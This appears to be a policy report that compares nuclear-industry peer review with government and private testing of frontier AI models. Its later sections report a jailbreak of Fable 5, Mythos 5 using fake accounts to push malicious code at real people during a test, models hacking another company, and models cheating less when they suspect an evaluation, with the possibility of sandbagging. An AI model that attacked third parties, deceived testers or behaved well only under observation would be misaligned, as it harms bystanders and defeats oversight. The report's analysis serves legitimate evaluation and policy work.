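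In December Pate asked to see the company's internal investigation. The chief operating officer resisted but agreed after a long telephone call. INPO's representative found a stack of interview records about seven inches thick and no written analysis. Witnesses described video games, rubber band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. NRC inspectors have a legal right to an operator's records, but INPO had to argue for access to these records.

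Pate's letter called the crews' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and placed overall responsibility on the corporate nuclear organisation. The plant manager, supervisors and control room staff had lost their posts or faced other measures, but apparently nobody at headquarters had been held to account. INPO asked the company to give copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials, and supplied copies for every board member. Philadelphia Electric sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January, with a covering note that Pate had raised no new substantive issues. The company's president, John Austin, resigned five days later.

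The NRC closed the plant, but INPO probably did more than the NRC to change the people who ran the company. INPO's criticism had much more influence, however, once the plant was shut and could not restart without the NRC's approval. Before the NRC ordered the shutdown, the company had responded to both reviewers with improvement programmes and reorganisations that did not solve the problem.

Partly to please the NRC, the company planned to put monitors around its crews. Pate also objected to the number of monitors, because they might weaken the authority of ordinary supervisors. He cited the General Electric engineers, saying that resentment of them had probably made the crews behave worse. That may be true, but those engineers were the ones who reported the crews.

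### The argument over secrecy

Pate's letter is unusual because the public can read it. INPO normally keeps its evaluations confidential, and expects members to do the same.

INPO officials defended this policy in GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). They argued that plant staff would be less open if their remarks might become public, and that companies would become defensive and aim only to meet the rules. INPO's reports also focus on where a plant falls short of excellence, so a reader could mistake possible improvements for dangers.

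Under the NRC rules that GAO described, resident inspectors had to read INPO's evaluation of their plant but could not keep it, copy it or use it as a basis for regulatory action. NRC staff could not name a case in which an INPO evaluation had led the agency to follow up a safety problem, and said inspectors usually knew about serious problems already. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, though in 1982 the agency had cut back one type of team inspection because INPO was doing similar work.

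The NRC did sometimes rely on INPO to warn the industry. Over two years, it dropped about 12 public notices because INPO had already sent operators a confidential report on the same problem. It was issuing about 90 notices a year at the time. One dropped notice concerned badly adjusted relief valves at three plants, so the public did not learn that the NRC considered the problem important enough for a notice. GAO recommended that the agency issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent.

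Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the advocacy group Public Citizen, had meanwhile sued the NRC under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records but exempts confidential commercial information. Judge Edwards recounted in an earlier ruling in the case, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, that INPO had shared safety reports with the NRC since 1982 and that in 1984 the agency refused to release them. The reports analysed accidents and equipment failures across the industry and were separate from the graded evaluations of individual plants.

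On 21 August 1992 the full appeals court in Washington ruled for the NRC and reconsidered what the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) called longstanding precedent. According to ELR's legal digest *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the exemption now covers any commercial or financial information that a company gives the government voluntarily and would not customarily make public. Under this rule, the court did not have to weigh each report's value to the public. The NRC also reads plant evaluations without keeping them, which protects them further because people cannot request a document that the agency does not hold.

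Public Citizen obtained some evaluations anyway. In December 1993 it compared INPO's and the NRC's assessments of 56 facilities and reported many disparities. The NRC prepared a separate response about Davis-Besse, and its chairman, Ivan Selin, wrote that this should help resolve the group's concerns.

That exchange took place years before boric acid ate through the vessel head at Davis-Besse. INPO has not published its evaluations from the years when the acid was building up, so outsiders cannot check whether its teams noticed or what rating they gave the plant. INPO responded quickly once the damage was discovered. In 2002 it sent operators a report on failures of safety culture at the plant, with recommendations that every American station carried out. The next year it began special reviews of boric acid corrosion.

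In the early 1980s a typical American plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91% and most plants had no such shutdowns in a year. Better maintenance and training, which INPO promoted, plausibly explain part of this improvement. But the NRC was also changing its rules, and owners earned more when their plants ran without interruption. If INPO's ratings were public, researchers could at least test whether plants with poor ratings went on to have more trouble.

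Secrecy plausibly encourages candour among control room staff who might describe their own mistakes. Peach Bottom is weaker support for this argument, because the company's executives were defensive for years in private, and INPO made more progress when it told more people. A compromise would be to keep confidential what individuals tell reviewers and publish each plant's rating after a delay.

The question has become more pressing as the NRC cuts its own inspections. NRC chairman Ho Nieh has defended the cuts by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh may be right, but he is relying partly on reviews that the public cannot read to justify cutting inspections that are publicly reported.

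The IAEA offers a more open form of peer review through its Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) missions. At a government's request, international experts spend about three weeks at a plant comparing its practices with the agency's safety standards. They make recommendations but do not grade the plant or issue orders. The reports are commonly published, although the host government can object. Foreign experts can evidently criticise a plant in public, but the government that invites them can choose which plant they review.

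### An INPO for AI

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI developers have to INPO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry association in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its founding aims included safety research, common good practices and sharing knowledge with governments and researchers. It has published guidance on outside assessors.

In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, much as nuclear operators tell INPO about equipment failures. But neither the Forum's founding aims nor that agreement provides for members' staff to inspect one another's companies, or for a common score that chief executives would have to defend in front of their rivals. AI developers also have no equivalent of NEIL, which can make poor safety practices expensive before an accident.

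The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill considered whether a body like INPO would work for oil companies, and its reasoning is a useful test for AI. The oil industry could afford such a body, and one company's disaster could damage the others. The government also controlled access to offshore oil, so it could make membership a condition of drilling. The large AI developers can afford one too, but American law does not require them to hold anything like a reactor licence, which a government could make conditional on membership.

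It is less clear that an accident at one AI developer would harm the others. A serious accident could bring new laws for all of them, which would give them the same reason to cooperate that Three Mile Island gave reactor operators. But a smaller failure might send customers to a competitor. The companies that founded INPO also mostly served separate territories, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and guard the methods that a visiting expert from a rival would need to see.

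New reactor companies already show how this can weaken peer review. In April 2026 Camacho reported that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, which has had support from OpenAI's Sam Altman, hoped to join that year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit until the company knew what the NRC would require. INPO has been negotiating confidentiality agreements with new developers who want to protect their designs. It has trouble recruiting start-ups despite decades of experience and strong support from established operators.

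AI developers have tried a limited form of peer review. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for dangerous or deceptive behaviour and published the results, whereas INPO does not publish its own. But the models were already public, so the findings could not affect their launch. Testing a model also reveals much less about how a company makes decisions than a two-week visit to the company would.

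The oil spill inquiry also warned against letting an industry police itself without a strong regulator. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after firms including Bear Stearns had failed to allow for a sharp fall in house prices.

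## The United States government's AI testing centre

The US government tests frontier AI models through a small centre in the Commerce Department. Developers give the centre access by voluntary agreement, and it has no power to license a model or block a launch. Since the start of 2025, it has had two changes of name and more than two changes of director.

### From safety institute to CAISSI

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* traces to a 2023 Biden administration executive order. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic became the first developers to sign testing agreements with the centre.

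On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, but said the centre would keep AI systems secure. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the survival of the institute's core mission and said lawmakers still had to give the centre enough resources and authority.

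The centre continued to test models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and President Trump's AI plan.

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. As a result, CAISI took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on 12 October, less than two weeks after the order.

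The centre exists because the executive branch decided to create it, as was true of the reactor safeguards committee before 1957. A June bill text published by the House Science Committee (2026) would require Commerce to set up a similar centre within NIST, under another name.

### How a test works

The current agreements let the government evaluate a model before and after its public release and carry out related research. Because the agreements are voluntary, the developer decides when to hand over the model.

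To find out what a model could help an attacker do, testers need a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because they learn little about what the model can do when it refuses. Developers often supply such a version. To find out whether the safeguards work, testers leave them on and try to get past them.

NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks the centre should concentrate on. The centre also checks models from rival countries for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone could trigger later. Outside partners supply some of the tests. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a set of test questions developed through a partnership with the centre. DualChem is meant to help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry, according to FedScoop's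 *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

The list of main risks, which NIST presents as examples, does not mention models that escape their developers' control. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar cases of its own. A test of hacking skill can show that a model is able to do this, but not whether it would do so without being asked.

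The centre develops and runs tests with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office. It needs their help because it leads only unclassified evaluations, while much of what the government knows about weapons and cyberattacks is secret. The agencies and the developer can learn the results directly, but the public learns them only if the government or the developer publishes them.

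### The test of Fable 5's safeguards

One result is public because the developer, Anthropic, published it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) that used the wording of requests to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*.

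On 12 June the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

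Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests and blocks those it judges harmful. When the classifier blocks a request, another model, Opus 4.8, answers it. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than the old one did. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and the model returned the next day.

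The 99% figure covers one technique, and an attacker can try more than once. Suppose that each attempt had a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others. Then over 100 attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

This calculation is pessimistic, since Anthropic can notice a user who keeps trying, and it says the leaked answers are of little use. But it shows why a reader would want to know how many attempts the testers made and how they varied them. A report from CAISI could have supplied those details, but the public instead has CAISI's verdict from Anthropic, whose product CAISI was judging.

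Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were already that good, it is hard to justify the ban with CAISI's opinion of them. The government may have decided that even one working jailbreak was too many for such a capable model, or it may have acted on information that CAISI's tests did not cover.

### The unpublished White House framework

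Ten days before the ban, Trump had signed an executive order on testing frontier models. An earlier draft would have made 90 days of testing mandatory, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework.

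Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning that its hacking abilities pass a certain threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides with the help of a classified benchmark. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer can also choose those partners together.

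The order sets a maximum of 30 days, counted back from the release to partners, so a developer could offer a week and still comply. Press accounts have described this as a review 30 days before public release, which would normally come later than the release to partners. The order also states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence or any other requirement for government permission.

The order does not name CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency were to lead the work and consult Commerce through the director of NIST. Reuters nevertheless reports that the centre has a role in the administration's pre-deployment testing. Lawyers at WSGR Data Advisor point out that the order sets no deadline for the government to respond to a developer. They add that developers may learn little about how officials judged their models, which would make the result hard to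 challenge.

A White House official told Semafor that the framework was ready by the 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Three days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies reviewed it in Washington. CBS News reported in September that the White House had finalised the framework in August but still not released it. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. The order is otherwise the best public guide to its terms.

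The White House has not explained why it is keeping its AI model evaluation framework secret. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) considered national security and a wish to avoid outside comment as possible reasons, but found no evidence to decide between them. The headline quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to governing such an important technology by rules that are both secret and voluntary.

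There is good reason to hide the benchmark, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and so stay below the threshold. But publishing the procedure, including how long testers have, who reads their results and what happens when they find a problem, would not help anyone cheat. The order describes only the benchmarking process as classified. Semafor pointed out that the secrecy also forces a company that missed the briefing to decide whether to join without having read the terms.

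The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Whether testing has delayed a launch

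Government testing has delayed at least one release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In late June 2026, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to release the model at first only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

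On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was postponing the full launch at the government's request, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6*. The news site AlgeriaTech reported that about 20 organisations received the model early and that CAISI carried out the government's review. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* reported that Commerce approved a wider release after further testing and that OpenAI launched the model on 9 July.

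It is unclear how much of this wait the government caused. Fortune (2026) reported that human testers were going to spend two more weeks looking for vulnerabilities before the launch, so OpenAI might not have released the model much sooner. No published finding supports the delay. The White House made its request before the further testing, and OpenAI's tests had put the model below the company's highest threshold for cyber risk. In trials on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model had found the beginnings of an attack but had not produced a working one.

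The Fable 5 case was more drastic, but it interrupted a product already on sale, and the ban came from the government's export powers. Those powers probably also influenced OpenAI. The White House only made a request, but it did so 13 days after the government had forced a rival's best models off the market. FirstEnergy's president said that a phone call from an unconvinced NRC would have been enough to shut Davis-Besse early. OpenAI similarly yielded to an informal request, but the NRC clearly had the power to issue an order, while it was unclear whether the White House did.

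### Ten million dollars and an acting director

AI developers do not fund the centre, so they cannot use payments to get lenient tests. But its budget is small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had more than 60 times as much in fiscal year 2004. OpenAI is among those asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

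The government also expects the centre to help the industry it tests. NIST describes it as the industry's main contact in government and asks it to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission a similar dual role in the 1950s, promoting and regulating nuclear power. CAISI's conflict is milder because it does not regulate anyone, but an unfavourable report on an American model could still make it harder for the centre to promote American technology.

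The centre's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, as director and reportedly forced Burns out after four days. Chris Fall took over, then resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also been acting director. A permanent director with some standing in Washington might have been able to defend the staff's right to publish, or at least ask for a larger budget.

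In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes the news to the *Wall Street Journal*. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August.

The halt does not seem to cover everything, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. If the centre may still publish on Chinese models but not on American ones, the public is missing the reports it most needs, because very few outsiders can test an unreleased American model, whereas anyone can download and test GLM-5.2. National security could be a fair reason to withhold details of a model's hacking ability, but the centre could still publish a list of the models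 it had tested, how many days it had with each and whether the developer fixed the problems it found.

### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters, citing The Information, added that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there.

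Critics of the arrangement worry that politics will influence judgements about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials could alter or tone down a finding to please AI companies. There is no public example of this, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing a changed conclusion if the centre's reports stay private. If Lutnick did invite the two White House officials in April, they may already have been helping to run the centre when the order to stop publishing arrived in June, though this does not establish who gave the order.

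Others think the move could make the centre more prominent, and perhaps better funded, by bringing it closer to the president. The extra funding is still only a hope, but greater prominence is plausible because the request to limit GPT-5.6 came from Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices. A tester who works for them has a better chance of affecting a launch than one in a small division of NIST.

Stein's point that the NRC's technical staff need the freedom to give their own advice also applies to CAISSI. It has no outside committee like the ACRS to publish a second opinion, and its staff have reportedly been unable to publish their findings on leading models since June. Letting them publish again would do more to answer the critics than moving three officials back to Commerce.

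## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

The British government tests frontier AI models through the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute has a larger budget than the US centre and has kept publishing findings on leading American models. But it gets access to those models before release only if their developers agree, and in September 2026 the White House asked two developers to withhold theirs.

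### A research body inside a government department

Britain set up the institute after hosting the world's first AI safety summit in 2023, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It is a taxpayer-funded research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Associated Press's comparison of its budget with that of the US centre, which taxpayers also fund, implies that the British institute receives roughly $80 million a year. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

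*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI's 2024 account of its first year, describes the institute's safety evaluation team as one of the largest anywhere. Its staff tested whether models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or hack a computer, and whether they could manipulate people or act in ways that limit human control. They also tested whether safeguards held up under attack. The department they work for also promotes Britain's technology industry, so ministers have some reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models the institute tests.

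The institute does not license models and cannot stop a launch. In 2024 it also declined to certify them, because it thought the science was not mature enough for an outside tester to say confidently that a system was safe. A clean result from UK AISI therefore means only that its staff did not find a particular danger with the tests and time they had.

### What the institute needs from developers

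According to the 2024 account, testers ask for both the version of each model that the public will use and a "helpful only" version, which does not refuse harmful requests. They also want to switch the developer's other safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for a particular task. These requests go well beyond ordinary black-box access, though they do not include the model's weights.

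The institute also wants regular talks with the developer's own testers, who can share their results and the methods that draw out the model's best performance. These talks help because testers who handle a model badly will underestimate what it can do. They also make the evaluation less independent, since an outsider who calibrates against the developer's results may repeat the developer's mistakes.

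To protect developers' secrets, the institute gives each company and each pre-release test a code name, and only named staff have access. It also wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests, because a developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident.

The time the institute needs depends on what it finds. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they show a worrying jump in ability, staff spend another week or two devising new attacks and examining individual results by hand. The deepest tests, which can include experiments on whether people do a task better with the model's help, take several weeks. Testing a model that triggered every stage could easily take more than a month. To save time, the institute designs its tests and drafts its reports before the model arrives. It has also considered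 doing most of the work on an earlier, similar version of the model, but in 2024 nobody had settled how similar the two versions would have to be.

Two years later, testing time before a launch could still be short. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November. In those four days of testing, the institute had the model attack a simulated company network 12 times. Half of the attempts took more than 15 hours and none took less than five. Together they took more than four days, so the institute must have run several at once. It is easy to run automated tests in parallel, but harder to speed up an expert who needs a fortnight to think of new attacks.

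The institute has also had to reconsider how much freedom to give models during tests. In July 2026, during one of the institute's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that other people would use, which is known as a supply-chain attack. It targeted real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a developer to approve the code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI explained that the model had not escaped from a sealed environment. Staff had deliberately given it internet access, and the filters that normally block hacking requests were off, because the institute wanted to measure the most the model could do. Both choices were common practice among evaluators.

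The institute has since tightened the security of its tests. Developers can also tighten the terms on which outsiders test their models. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testers, including how it handles requests for internet access, after a separate incident that month at Irregular, a private evaluator. There are good safety reasons for tighter terms, but they also let the company decide how realistic an outside test may be.

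### Breaking into Zero Energy

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), UK AISI described its hardest hacking test so far. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a complete simulated computer network for a model to attack. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted weak route, so a model had to discover its own way in.

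The network had separate corporate, management and research sections. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of its defences, including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that protects individual machines. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. To succeed, it had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the research section's administrator password. The institute gave the models only this objective.

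| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its ranges before, and it had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer.

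The conditions favoured the attacker. The models' safeguards against hacking were off. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI watched the network and responded to what the models did. In a real company, security staff might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack and cut off the connection. The institute had also turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects login credentials, because they worked badly inside the simulation. The machines lacked the latest security updates.

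The institute also misconfigured the router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. They still had no login, but they effectively started with a foothold. The next version of the range will test outside and inside starting points separately.

Twelve successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence about this particular network. Even a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage that only about once in 20 times:

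0.78¹² = 0.05

But every attempt was made on a network with the same router error and no defenders. Shared conditions like these, or like the maintenance mistake described in the first section that disabled both pumps, can make repeated results look more independent than they are. More runs on the same network could not show how much the error had helped.

Some conditions made the test harder or could have hidden part of the models' ability. The network was smaller than most companies', so it had fewer ways in, and the models had no internet access. A larger budget or a skilled human partner might also have improved the results. The institute therefore describes its findings as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

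### What the result adds to OpenAI's rating

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it rated the model Critical, the top tier of hacking risk in its safety framework. A model reaches this tier if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches this tier if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

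UK AISI's result is relevant to the second criterion, and the institute concluded that it supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one tier lower, failed every attempt, so the results also matched the difference in OpenAI's ratings. This agreement adds some evidence because the institute built its own network, so a flaw in OpenAI's tests would not automatically have affected the institute's result.

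It is less clear whether Zero Energy counts as a hardened target. The private evaluator Irregular had also tested GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed in attacks on fully hardened targets. Three months later, UK AISI reported that the same model had beaten Zero Energy in every completed run. Both findings may be right, since the evaluators attacked different targets and Zero Energy had a faulty router and nobody defending it. But the field has no agreed measure of how hardened a network is, so it is hard to say which test came closer to OpenAI's definition.

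OpenAI also had little reason to exaggerate the danger of a model it wanted to sell, although a reputation for power can attract customers. Outsiders have more reason to question its judgement that it could safely release a Critical model. That judgement depended on safeguards, which were off in the British test. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told the *Guardian* it had launched the model with tighter safeguards on high-risk hacking requests and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The Zero Energy result is a good reason to want those safeguards, but it is not evidence that they work. The public did not see the result until two weeks after the launch.

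UK AISI publishes findings that developers will not like. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Six weeks later the institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so OpenAI had evidently not withheld its next model because of the criticism.

### When a model suspects a test

Zero Energy measured what models can do, while other tests measure whether a model misbehaves when it has the chance. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The underlying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues'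 *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

The 96% figure does not mean that the model was sure it was in a test, or that suspicion made it behave better. If it suspected a test just as often during ordinary work, it might behave much the same in both settings. Testers have a serious problem if suspicion is common in tests, rare in real use and strong enough to change what the model does.

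peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, looked for such a change in Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released alongside Mythos 5.2. On a task that tempted the model to cheat, it did so in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line to the prompt stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days, compared the rates on only one task, and called the results very tentative.

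Suppose, for illustration, that a model cheats 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time when it does not. Suppose also that it is suspicious in 96% of tests but only 10% of real work. Then:

cheating in tests = 0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34% = 8%

cheating in real work = 0.10 × 7% + 0.90 × 34% = 31%

The tester would measure about a quarter of the real rate. Running the same test a thousand more times would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

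After the July incident, UK AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested. But according to XenoSpectrum, they disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. Good behaviour in the tests could result from either.

Tests can still catch a badly behaved model, though they offer much less reassurance about one that behaves well. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even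 when the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

Nuclear plant managers who know when inspectors are coming have a similar advantage. They can tidy the control room and put their best crew on shift. INPO's announced visits to Peach Bottom did not reveal how badly the crews behaved. Advance notice matters less when inspectors examine equipment, because a plant cannot restore 6 inches of corroded steel before they arrive. Hacking tests are more like equipment checks because a model cannot fake a successful break-in, although it could fail on purpose.

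The comparison is limited because managers decide to prepare a plant for a visit, whereas a model may recognise a test even when its developer wants an honest result. Resident inspectors can arrive unannounced, leaving managers no time to prepare. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to study records of how a model behaves in real use, which the developer holds.

### Which government tests first

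On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. As Stan recounts, a senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

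Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. It announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the government to widen access at home and abroad. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for British testing, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). OpenAI declined to comment, so it is unclear whether it withheld anything.

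The American argument has some force, because a model that is good at hacking may find flaws in American systems, and the government would want to fix them before more people had the model. But UK AISI had been testing unreleased models since its first year, and the risk of sharing one more with an ally's testers has to be weighed against the value of a second opinion. Under the voluntary American framework, the government may also have a model for up to 30 days before other partners receive it. If British testers had to wait until then, a developer would have to launch later or give them less time.

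On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, and that developers could again give the institute early access. The administration and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times. A month later the institute was testing the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is consistent with the report. Butcher (2026) called the reversal a big win for Britain in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. The British government was preparing to call for tougher AI security measures and international regulation.

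The institute had lost access to a leading model because a foreign government objected. A developer's consent did not guarantee access if the developer also needed to stay on good terms with Washington, which had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide in June. A reactor operator that turned away an NRC inspector would be breaking federal rules, but no such rule applied to Anthropic when it withheld Mythos 5.1, and the institute could only ask for the model.

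A British law requiring tests before a model goes on sale in Britain might not have changed this, because Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations and there were no British sales to block. Such a law would give Britain more influence over models that companies want to sell there, but those companies would still have to follow American export controls. UK AISI regained its early access in October because the US government changed its position, which it could do again.

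## Private evaluators who test models before release

Private evaluators test many of the same unreleased models as UK AISI and CAISI. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do unaided and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Irregular specialises in testing models for hacking ability. According to Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), it was unclear around 2024 whether developers would accept such testing, but the practice has since become largely standard. Testing still requires the developer's consent, and the developer can set many of the terms.

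### Who pays the evaluators

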